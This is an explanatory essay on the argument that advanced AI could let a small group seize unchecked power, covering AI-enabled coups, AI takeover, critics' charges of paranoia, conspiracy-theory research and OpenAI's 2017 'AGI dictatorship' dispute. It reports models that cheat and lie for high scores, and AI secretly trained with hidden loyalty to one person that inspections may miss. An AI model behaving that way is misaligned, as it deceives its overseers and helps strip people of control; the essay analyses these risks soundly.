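# How arguments about AI and concentrated power have been received, and why critics call them paranoid

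## What the argument about AI and concentrated power claims

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), power concentration means a small group gaining largely unchecked power over everyone else. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could bring this about in one country or worldwide, because it could do the work that rulers have always needed other people to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single country, company or even person ends up with almost all global power. The argument has had a mixed reception. Some critics dispute its premises, find it improbable or think other problems are more pressing, while others say its proponents are paranoid or have something to gain.

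### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that every ruler in history has depended on the cooperation of many people. In *These Parchment Barriers*, an essay for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, Ball describes political power as a monopoly on legitimate force. That monopoly has always consisted of soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, funded by taxpayers who had to be willing to pay. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought that rulers had only opinion to support them.

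A ruler needs enough people to keep doing their jobs, even if they do so grudgingly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence to AI over time, explains how dependence on security forces restrains a government. The government cannot antagonize them too much, or do too much harm to the population it recruits them from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. The rest of the population can also threaten to protest or, as a last resort, revolt.

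The second step is that AI could do these people's work. Ball expects that autonomous systems may soon let a state use force without needing soldiers or police officers to cooperate. The state could draw its revenue from the output of data centers instead of wages and automate much of the bureaucracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and shut it down before protesters could put pressure on anyone. Today's systems cannot do all this. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning.

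The third step is that whoever directs the machines no longer needs the consent of the people the machines replaced. But replacement does not by itself determine how many people direct the machines. A parliament could in principle govern an automated army by law, much as parliaments govern human armies now. Proponents therefore need some reason to expect that only a few people will have control, and they give at least two.

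The argument claims that developers can train an AI system to obey a particular person. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers an AI loyal to a company's chief executive rather than to the ordinary chain of command, and compares a government that relied on it to one staffed by foreign double agents. The argument also points to the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the very fast AI progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI. Cotra notes that the leading companies have stayed within a few months of one another, but argues that in an intelligence explosion the same few months would amount to a much larger gap in capability. In a hypothetical case where capability doubles once a year, a three-month lead would make a company's systems about 19 percent more capable than its rival's. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would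 make them eight times as capable.

The last step in the argument is that such control might be hard to reverse. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list ways that people at the top have lost power: generals and senior officials turned on them, workers and soldiers withheld their labor, foreign rivals outdid them, or they died. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken each of these checks. A leader with loyal AI systems needs generals and officials less, and people have little to withhold once their labor has lost its value. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could keep rivals behind. A leader's death might also matter less, because AI systems could continue to act on the leader's values.

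Stead and Hobbs build this permanence into their definition of extreme power concentration. AI must help a small group gain power, the group must use that power to severely disempower most people, and nobody must be able to meaningfully contest or undo the result. Someone can accept one of these parts and reject the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone establishes neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, so anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, tries to explain how the harm would come about. Rulers whom nobody can check might commit atrocities, as the Khmer Rouge did when they murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and even kind rulers would leave almost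 everyone else without a political voice. 80,000 Hours considers these specific arguments less robust than the intuition that a handful of people should not decide the future, and grants that people under such rule might still be materially well off.

Power could become concentrated without a military coup. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a United States in which candidates still compete for votes and people are happy because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Ball also thinks people could be losing power while still voting.

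### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People use the phrase "concentration of power in AI" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Market concentration, the dominance of a market by a few companies, already exists in AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced systems and what research they can do.

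A related worry is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain, for instance by shutting out competitors. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, makes a similar complaint about the commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. He writes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides for no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. Even so, a company can dominate its market and strongly influence its own supervision while still paying its taxes and obeying the courts.

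The claim that people could use AI to seize power goes much further. Its central case is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group takes control of a state using AI systems instead of the human supporters a coup normally needs. There is some precedent for a business becoming a government. Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy*, an opinion column, describes how the East India Company began as a trading company and went on to wage wars, collect taxes and govern territory in India. The company needed an army to do this, and the AI argument adds the new idea that a future company might not need soldiers.

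In an AI takeover, the AI systems themselves seize control, and the people who run them lose it along with everyone else. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He would put the chance of a takeover at around 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The economist Basu writes in *How to stop the AI apocalypse* that AI agents could turn against their creators, but he finds it more realistic that a few super-wealthy people would use AI systems under their control to set up an Orwellian global state.

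In an AI-enabled coup, people seize power using AI systems that obey them, whereas an AI takeover requires systems that disobey. A good reply to one fear can therefore leave the other unaddressed. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to the idea that AI may be on the verge of acting on its own motivations or in its own interests. If that is right, it seriously weakens the argument that AI could take over, but not the argument about AI-enabled coups, because an obedient tool would suit a plotter better than one with its own motives. The essay accepts that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage, and it names governments among those who could misuse it. A reader who took "power concentration" to mean a revolt of the machines could easily think the essay had answered the argument about concentrated power.

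Cotra points out that one remedy, keeping several AI companies evenly matched, would limit the power of any one of them, but that a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe.

### Five kinds of reply

Replies to the argument fall into five kinds, and the claim that an AI company's leader could one day control a state can illustrate all of them. Cotra describes two ways this might happen after a fast intelligence explosion. The police and the military might come to depend on one company's AI for protection against that same AI, which the company might have trained to be loyal to its chief executive. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten even the US military.

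Critics can dispute the argument's premises. Linch, a reader who commented on Cotra's essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalize the AI companies, and that the executive branch would then control which models they release and much of what developers train the models to aim for. In that case, the company's leader would not have the freedom to act that the claim requires. Linch added that nationalization brings its own power concentration problems, so this objection answers the concern about a chief executive but doesn't rule out a president concentrating power. Critics could also deny that an intelligence explosion will happen, in which case the leading company may never pull far enough ahead.

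Someone else might accept that every step is possible and still think the whole sequence improbable. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, but only about an 8 percent chance that this happens through a company leader alone, mainly because the company's own government could notice the threat and is strong enough to stop it. Both figures assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human minds, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who sees a 50 percent chance that both assumptions hold would therefore put the company routes at about 4 percent. The figures also concern control of humanity's whole future, which is much more than control of one state, and nonplus says they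 rest on gut estimates.

These numbers differ from p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports two well-known examples. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a p(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable", though he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Neither number measures the chance that a chief executive ends up running a country. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic complaint that no validated model or method produced such figures. That is a reason to distrust a low p(doom) as much as a high one.

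The third reply is that a company's leader might one day control a state, but other problems matter more. Harford has a similar worry about AI risk in general, which he thinks has distracted people from dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. A common version in debates about AI, known as the distraction argument, is that attention to long-run AI risks takes attention away from harms already happening.

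Critics who allege a hidden motive explain the warning by what the person giving it stands to gain. Breakthrough Journal reports one such reading of the AI industry's recent calls to slow down, that executives want relief from spending enormous sums on a race none of them can win. Critics could make a similar charge against an AI executive who warns that an AI company could become powerful enough to control a state. They might say that he hopes for regulatory capture, in the form of rules that his own firm can afford to follow and smaller ones cannot, or that he simply likes how powerful the warning makes his product sound.

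Critics who call the worry paranoid attribute it to the state of mind of the people who hold it. They say that people who imagine a chief executive ruling a country see plots everywhere or have read too much science fiction. The word "doomer", a mostly dismissive label for people who expect or warn of catastrophe from AI, can carry the same charge. This reply is sometimes hard to tell from a claim about probability. "That's far-fetched" may be a judgment of the odds or of the speaker, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the critic what evidence would change their mind.

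Evidence about the world can settle whether a premise is false or the outcome is improbable. It can also largely settle whether other problems matter more, though that ranking depends partly on how much one cares about distant and uncertain harms. Useful evidence would include whether the leading company's advantage is growing, whose orders military AI systems follow, and how readily governments step in when a company becomes too strong. Charges of hidden motive and paranoia are about the speaker. There can be good evidence for them too, such as a record of lobbying, but it doesn't show whether an AI company's leader could control a state.

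The speaker matters more when a warning rests on personal judgment than when it rests on evidence others can check. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment that people accept largely on trust, so they can fairly ask about his interests and temperament. Anyone can check Ball's premise that rulers have needed soldiers and taxpayers against the historical record, without knowing who employs him.

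## What it means to call a political fear paranoid

The best-known account of paranoia in politics is *The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, in which the American historian Richard Hofstadter (1964) described a style of mind that combines "heated exaggeration, suspiciousness, and conspiratorial fantasy". He borrowed the word "paranoid" from medicine but did not mean it as a diagnosis. He thought the style mattered because more or less normal people used it.

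Hofstadter found examples throughout American history. In 1797 Americans began reading a book by the Scottish scientist John Robison, who claimed that the Illuminati, a Bavarian society devoted to the rule of reason, were plotting to overthrow every government in Europe. New England ministers were soon preaching against the Illuminati. Other Americans later suspected the Freemasons and the Catholic Church. In 1951 Senator Joseph McCarthy accused George Marshall, who had been Secretary of State, of taking part in an immense conspiracy to weaken the United States. Robert Welch, a retired candy manufacturer who led the John Birch Society, concluded that President Eisenhower was a Communist agent.

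These writers believed that the survival of whole political orders was at stake and that time was running out. They imagined a wholly evil enemy who steered history by his own will, often through a special source of power such as control of the press or a secret method of influencing minds. Since they thought compromise with such an enemy was impossible, they demanded total victory. They gave great weight to defectors, such as former Masons and runaway nuns. They also collected evidence obsessively. McCarthy's 96-page pamphlet had 313 footnotes, and Welch's attack on Eisenhower had a hundred pages of bibliography and notes.

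Hofstadter granted that the fears usually began with something reasonable. The Masons were a secret society of influential men with special obligations to one another, and some Communists had found places in the American government. In his view, writers went wrong when they drew conclusions that such facts could not support. Robison seems to have kept his book as factual as he could until he judged the Illuminati's morals and political influence.

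Hofstadter meant the term "paranoid style" to be pejorative, because he thought the style had more affinity for bad causes than for good ones. But he added that people can also argue for a sound cause in the paranoid style, since style has more to do with how people believe an idea than with whether it is true. His examples included some abolitionists, who thought that a slaveholders' conspiracy controlled the United States. Even if they exaggerated the conspiracy, they were right that slavery should end.

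A critic who shows that a warning is in the paranoid style has therefore described how the warning is argued, and still has to show that it is false. The style can be weak evidence. If it goes with bad causes more often than good ones, a reader with no time to check the facts might reasonably trust the warning less, though a reader who can check them has little need to rely on style.

The argument that AI could concentrate power has some of Hofstadter's marks. The stakes are as high as any he described, since the result might be permanent, and advanced AI closely resembles the special source of power he described. But the argument doesn't need a villain. Ball's point about soldiers and officials applies to any state that could replace them with machines, whatever its present leaders are like. Some proponents, such as nonplus, also express the kind of doubt that Welch did not. The word "paranoia",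 which the investor Marc Andreessen used in 2023 about fears of AI, therefore only partly fits the argument, though it could fit better if a more excitable proponent argued from the same premises.

Malik (2024), in *On the Legacy of the Paranoid Style in American Politics*, thinks that Hofstadter was often wrong about both the paranoid style and populism, and that his mistakes have shaped much of the later debate. Malik describes him as a Cold War liberal who saw social consensus, not class conflict, as the defining feature of American history. A historian with that outlook might be too quick to see people who accuse the powerful as strange.

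### Should people distrust conspiracy theories as a class?

Philosophers have a closely related disagreement about whether people should distrust conspiracy theories as a class or judge each one on its evidence. *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data* (Buenting and Taylor, 2010) introduced the names "generalism" for the first view and "particularism" for the second, which Buenting and Taylor hold.

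On a neutral definition, a conspiracy theory is any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as an important cause. The official account of the September 11 attacks is then a conspiracy theory, because it blames a secret plan by members of Al-Qaeda. Cassam (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories*, prefers to limit the term to theories that are speculative, contrary to received wisdom, extravagantly complicated, mostly the work of amateurs, and "self-sealing", by which he means immune to counterevidence. One of his examples is the theory that the attacks were an inside job.

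Cassam's best argument for distrusting such theories is based on how people discover real plots. The reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein exposed the Watergate conspiracy with the help of a well-placed source, Mark Felt of the FBI. Cassam contrasts them with Richard Popkin, an eminent historian of philosophy who wrote a book alleging a plot to kill President Kennedy. Popkin had no such source and no training in forensic pathology or ballistics, so he was in no position to find out whether the assassin had acted alone. Cassam thinks this is enough to make the theory suspect before anyone examines its details.

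Cassam also objects to self-sealing theories, whose believers take missing evidence as a sign that the plotters covered their tracks and contrary evidence as a false trail they laid. He thinks it is a mistake to treat some conspiracy theories as attempts at explanation. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery from 1903 about a supposed Jewish plot for world domination, was meant to incite violence against Jews and did not explain any event.

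*Some Conspiracy Theories* (Dentith, 2023) gives the best argument against the generalists. Each fault they describe belongs to some conspiracy theories, perhaps many, but not all, so one has to examine a theory to find out whether it has the fault. The general criticisms are still useful as guidelines for that examination, but they are not grounds for dismissing a theory.

Dentith also objects to settling the matter by definition. The philosopher M. Giulia Napolitano has proposed that a conspiracy theory is a belief in a conspiracy that the believer holds in a "self-insulated" way, so that no evidence can count against it. Nobody can rationally hold such a belief, but Dentith points out that the irrationality then comes from the definition. A critic who adopts this definition still has to find out whether a given person would ignore contrary evidence.

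More recent work has shifted the argument to who has authority. *Rethinking conspiracy theories* (2022) criticizes generalists for concentrating on theories from outside dominant institutions and neglecting those that, it says, come from the institutions themselves. McCarthy's accusations, which he made as a sitting senator, might be an example. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) defends distrust of conspiracy theories by defining them as theories undermined by the testimony of better-placed people. To use that definition against the AI argument, a critic would first have to say who those people are. An expert in training AI systems may know very little about coups, and vice versa.

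In practice, generalists and particularists are closer than their names suggest. Cassam starts out suspicious of conspiracy theories but is willing to examine individual ones, and Dentith accepts that many of them share the same faults. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, would drop both terms.

The argument about AI-enabled coups is a prediction, not an explanation of a past event, so it is not a conspiracy theory even in the neutral sense. Cassam's list can still help a reader assess it. The argument is speculative, as any prediction about future technology must be, and whether it is self-sealing depends on how each proponent responds to evidence.

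### Does the label change what people believe?

Scholars have long suspected that people use the phrase "conspiracy theory" to dismiss reasonable suspicions without discussing them. *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) reports two experiments on whether calling a claim a conspiracy theory makes people believe it less.

In Wood's first study, 150 Americans from an online platform for paid tasks rated how likely 20 statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen were general claims about cover-ups and abuses of power. The other five referred to real events, such as the US government's mind-control experiments on citizens who had not consented. Wood called the statements "conspiracy theories" for 67 participants and "ideas" for the other 83. The general claims averaged 2.46 in both groups. The statements about real events averaged 3.34 when called conspiracy theories and 3.23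 when called ideas, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Because the participants might already have made up their minds about these subjects, Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. He gave 802 Americans a mock news story in which Canada's ruling party denied misusing public money to pay for its re-election campaign. About half saw a headline with the words "Conspiracy Theories", and the rest saw "Corruption Allegations". On a scale from 1 to 7, average endorsement of the accusations was 4.81 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second. Again the difference was not statistically significant, although the sample was large enough to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect.

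In *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief* (2021), Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans and also found no convincing effect. Forty-two of the people who had read about "ideas" later remembered them as "conspiracy theories", so readers may apply the label themselves.

Douglas and her colleagues then asked whether disbelief leads people to use the label. Among 199 students at a British university, those who believed a statement less were somewhat more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory. The correlations were weak, at −0.17 for general claims and −0.22 for specific ones, and did not show whether the disbelief or the label came first. The researchers therefore showed 150 Americans pairs of statements that differed in plausibility. One pair consisted of the claims that the US government had deliberately caused the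 September 11 attacks and that it had deliberately caused the 2004 Asian tsunami. Participants applied the label more readily to the less plausible statements. A final study of 151 Americans, each of whom saw only the more plausible or only the less plausible versions, had the same result.

These studies suggest that the label reveals a speaker's beliefs more than it changes an audience's. The word "paranoid" may work similarly, though neither team tested it. If so, critics who call the fear of an AI-enabled coup paranoid are mainly telling their audience that they don't share it.

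This evidence is limited because the participants came from online platforms and one student pool, and few were likely to be strong believers in conspiracy theories. They also answered anonymously after brief exposure to the label, which is very different from hearing a respected colleague ridicule an idea. Wood suggests that the label might do more damage to the person's reputation than to the theory. Douglas and colleagues describe earlier French experiments consistent with this, in which people asked to write in support of a conspiracy theory feared social exclusion more than people who wrote against it. A charge of paranoia could therefore discourage people from speaking without changing anyone's mind about the danger.

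### How many people can keep a secret?

A better reason for doubting a supposed plot is that too many people would have to keep quiet about it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a mathematical model. He assumes that each participant has the same small chance, p, of exposing the plot in any year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak ends it. If N people take part throughout, the probability L that someone has exposed the plot after t years is

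L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. The rest of the formula converts this yearly chance into the chance of a leak over the whole period.

Grimes's lowest estimate of p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million per person per year. For a plot with 1,000 participants, the yearly risk of a leak is then about 0.41 percent. The chance of exposure within 25 years is 1 − exp(−0.0041 × 25), or about 9.7 percent. The table gives results for smaller and larger plots, and for Grimes's highest estimate of p, which is about 60 times greater.

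| Participants | Chance of exposure within 25 years, lowest leak rate | Chance of exposure within 25 years, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Grimes used the lowest rate to test some popular beliefs. If NASA had faked the moon landings and all 411,000 people who worked for it in 1965 had known, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 percent in less than four years.

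The data behind the leak rates are poor. Grimes derived them from only three scandals: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He did not know how many people had been aware of each, so he used rough staff numbers. For the surveillance program, he counted all 30,000 agency employees, though far fewer probably knew about it. Overcounting lowers the estimated leak rate per person, and Grimes did it deliberately to make conspiracies look easier to keep secret. But he could only study secrets that had come out, and he acknowledges that undiscovered plots might have much lower leak rates.

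The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Its formula works when the number of participants stays constant, as in the table, but Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. His graphs for those groups showed the probability that the secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible because exposure cannot be undone. In March 2016, *Correction* replaced the formula for changing groups with one that adds up the risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

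Grimes does not discuss AI, but his model can be applied to it. Large plots are implausible because so many people must stay silent, and proponents of the AI argument claim that a plotter with AI would need far fewer people. If AI could reduce the number of people who had to know from 10,000 to 10, the chance of exposure over 25 years would fall from 63 percent to 0.1 percent at the model's lowest leak rate. Someone who dismisses the fear of an AI-enabled coup because too many people would talk therefore assumes that the plot would still need that many people, which proponents deny.

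The inference concerns only secrecy, and the model covers only leaks by participants. Outsiders might still discover a small plot by inspecting the AI systems or noticing unusual orders. A coup that stayed secret until it began could still fail. Some forms of power concentration, such as the oligarchy with contented voters that Hadshar imagines, would not require a secret at all.

### Telling a paranoid argument from a worried one

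Cassam and Napolitano both object to beliefs that no evidence can change, which suggests testing whether the person making an argument names evidence that would count against it. A worried person can say what would be reassuring, while someone arguing in the paranoid way has an explanation ready for anything that might happen. Passing the test doesn't make an argument true, but it gives critics specific evidence to look for.

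The person also has to accept the evidence when it arrives. In 1951 Welch said that evidence from many sources showed Stalin would attack in October 1952. This was easy to check, and no attack came, but Welch later claimed that Communists had almost complete control of the American government. McCarthy argued that if the country's leaders had just been incompetent, some of their decisions would have served its interests by chance. That was a reasonable test, but he then treated even the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe, as part of the betrayal.

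Parts of the AI argument are easy to test. Cotra's claim that a lead of a few months could become decisive would look much weaker if AI systems took over most AI research and the top companies stayed level. The claim that a developer could secretly train a system to obey one person is harder to test, because a well-hidden loyalty and no loyalty at all can look the same from outside. A worried proponent would say in advance what kind of inspection could find such a loyalty, and would become less worried if a thorough one found nothing. If a proponent instead took every clean inspection as a sign of a better-hidden loyalty, no inspection could count against the claim.

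## Fears of an AI dictatorship before 2023

The fear that AI could help a few people rule everyone else is older than the companies that critics now accuse of exploiting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version of it ten years before OpenAI was founded. OpenAI's founders quarreled about it in private in 2017, when they were deciding who would control the company.

### Two early accounts of permanent rule

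*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency would need to be able to stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. The note appeared in a journal in 2006 and grew out of remarks Bostrom had published in 2002.

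Bostrom thought a singleton, or single world power, could arise if one group made a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. If surveillance and mind-control technologies then let the group suppress every internal challenge, its rule might last forever. Bostrom also explained why a bad singleton would be hard to correct. When one country ruins its economy, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see better societies to imitate. Under a singleton, people would have nowhere else to go and there would be no rival to intervene.

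Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form a singleton of some kind. Part of his evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organizations, but this is weak support because the number of independent states has more than doubled since 1945. He also thought a good singleton could prevent arms races, and might even stop an elite group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* focused on AI and argued that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world.

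In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) drew on the history of dictatorships to consider whether a totalitarian world order could last. Summarizing the chapter for Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they had not lasted very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. A lasting regime would therefore have to solve the problem of succession. Caplan thought technology might help by extending leaders' lives or exposing disloyal people, and that a world government would remove the free countries whose example undermines such regimes. AI was not central to his account, but Stead and Hobbs's suggestion that AI systems could go on acting on a dead leader's values is a possible answer to the succession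 problem.

Caplan discussed these dangers in a far calmer style than the heated one Hofstadter described. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that the volume containing his chapter "failed to scare me" and that only nuclear war gave him pause. He still thought that unlikely disasters deserved some study. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk is worth $70,000.

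Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the same volume, called the chapter on AI probably the most important but found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. The reviewer added that the argument depended little on speed, since it required only that being first brought an important advantage.

### Warnings from the future heads of AI companies

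Several people who now run AI companies warned about AI before they ran them. Scott Alexander later collected their statements on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and used the dates to rebut the charge of a corporate plot. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and said he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that governments should regulate it. In July 2017 Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he hoped the growing number of organizations building AI would cooperate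 on safety.

These statements were mostly about AI destroying humanity or companies neglecting safety in a race. They are good evidence of an early fear of AI takeover, but on their own they don't show that anyone feared concentrated power. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' private messages, which do show a fear of concentrated power.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In his draft of OpenAI's opening announcement that December, Musk hoped that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated", and Altman wrote in his version that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Two months later Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him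 "extreme mental stress" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

They responded to the fear of concentrated power by starting another AI company to build the technology themselves. Their first plan for governing it would also have kept power in few hands. Altman suggested, and Musk agreed, that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. In unclear cases, the two of them would decide what that meant, together with Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

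The founders also intended openness to be a safeguard, but they had doubts about it within weeks of OpenAI's launch. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that publishing AI research could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted that an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe system. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that everyone could share the benefits even if OpenAI didn't share the science, to which Musk answered "Yup".

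### The 2017 dispute over an "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or outdo people at most kinds of work. They and Musk agreed that OpenAI should set up a for-profit company to raise the money, but they could not agree on who would control it. According to messages that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. He also proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, would hold three seats.

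Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. His four appointees would have held a majority of the seven board seats, but only a quarter if the board grew to sixteen, as he expected. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board from growing and preserved his majority.

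Sutskever and Brockman had already given their conditions to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk. Her notes from August 2017 record that they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and on a guarantee that power over the company would spread out after the first two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

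On September 20 the two men sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended now. They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and therefore thought it would be a mistake to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

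One passage closely resembles, on a small scale, the later argument that AI weakens people's ability to check power by withholding their labor. Musk had apparently told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, saying that once the company was really on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over. Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018.

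The emails are better evidence of sincerity than public warnings, because the founders were writing to one another, not to customers or regulators. They did have shares and titles at stake, and talk of dictatorship may have helped them negotiate. But Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up their equity and personal control, and admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from objecting sooner. They did not explain in the email how control of a company would become control of a country or the world. The email shows that people building AI took the danger seriously in 2017, but not whether they were right.

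Two months after Musk's departure, OpenAI published a charter that committed it to avoid "enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The clause covers uses of the technology, but does not define "unduly" or specify who would judge. It also sets no limit on any one person's control of OpenAI, which the founders had fought over. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* reports that the company's 2026 principles oppose concentrating AI power in any single entity, including OpenAI, but finds them broad enough to allow almost any decision.

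### How the emails became public, and what the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. OpenAI responded that March by publishing emails in which Musk had urged the founders to raise far more money (Fortune, 2024). The "dictatorship" email came out later that year through the court case. In December, OpenAI reproduced it in a post and argued there that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. Both sides had reasons to release messages that embarrassed the other, so the published messages may not be a balanced sample.

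The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Each camp accused the other's leader of trying to control AGI, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). DW reported that Altman testified Musk had first suggested taking 90 percent of the equity. Altman also said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when the other founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while in control, Musk said he might pass it to his children. *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman also doubted Musk would ever step back, because Altman had seen how rarely the leaders of successful startups give up power.

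The testimony adds detail about what the founders feared, including hereditary control, which is not in the "Honest Thoughts" email. But Altman was a defendant recalling conversations from almost nine years earlier, and he had an obvious interest in making Musk look power-hungry. The 2017 emails are stronger evidence because the founders wrote them at the time.

The court did not decide whose account was right. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI's safety risks, though the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.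 Musk promised to appeal. In July he said that his effort to keep one company from dominating AI may have had the opposite effect, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### Why outsiders thought it was science fiction

Outsiders didn't know about the argument inside OpenAI and were responding to public warnings like Musk's, which many of them considered science fiction. The best-known reply came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, who said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's fears "hysterical". He also said that an AI disaster seemed far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence, and that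 machines would remain subservient unless people really messed something up.

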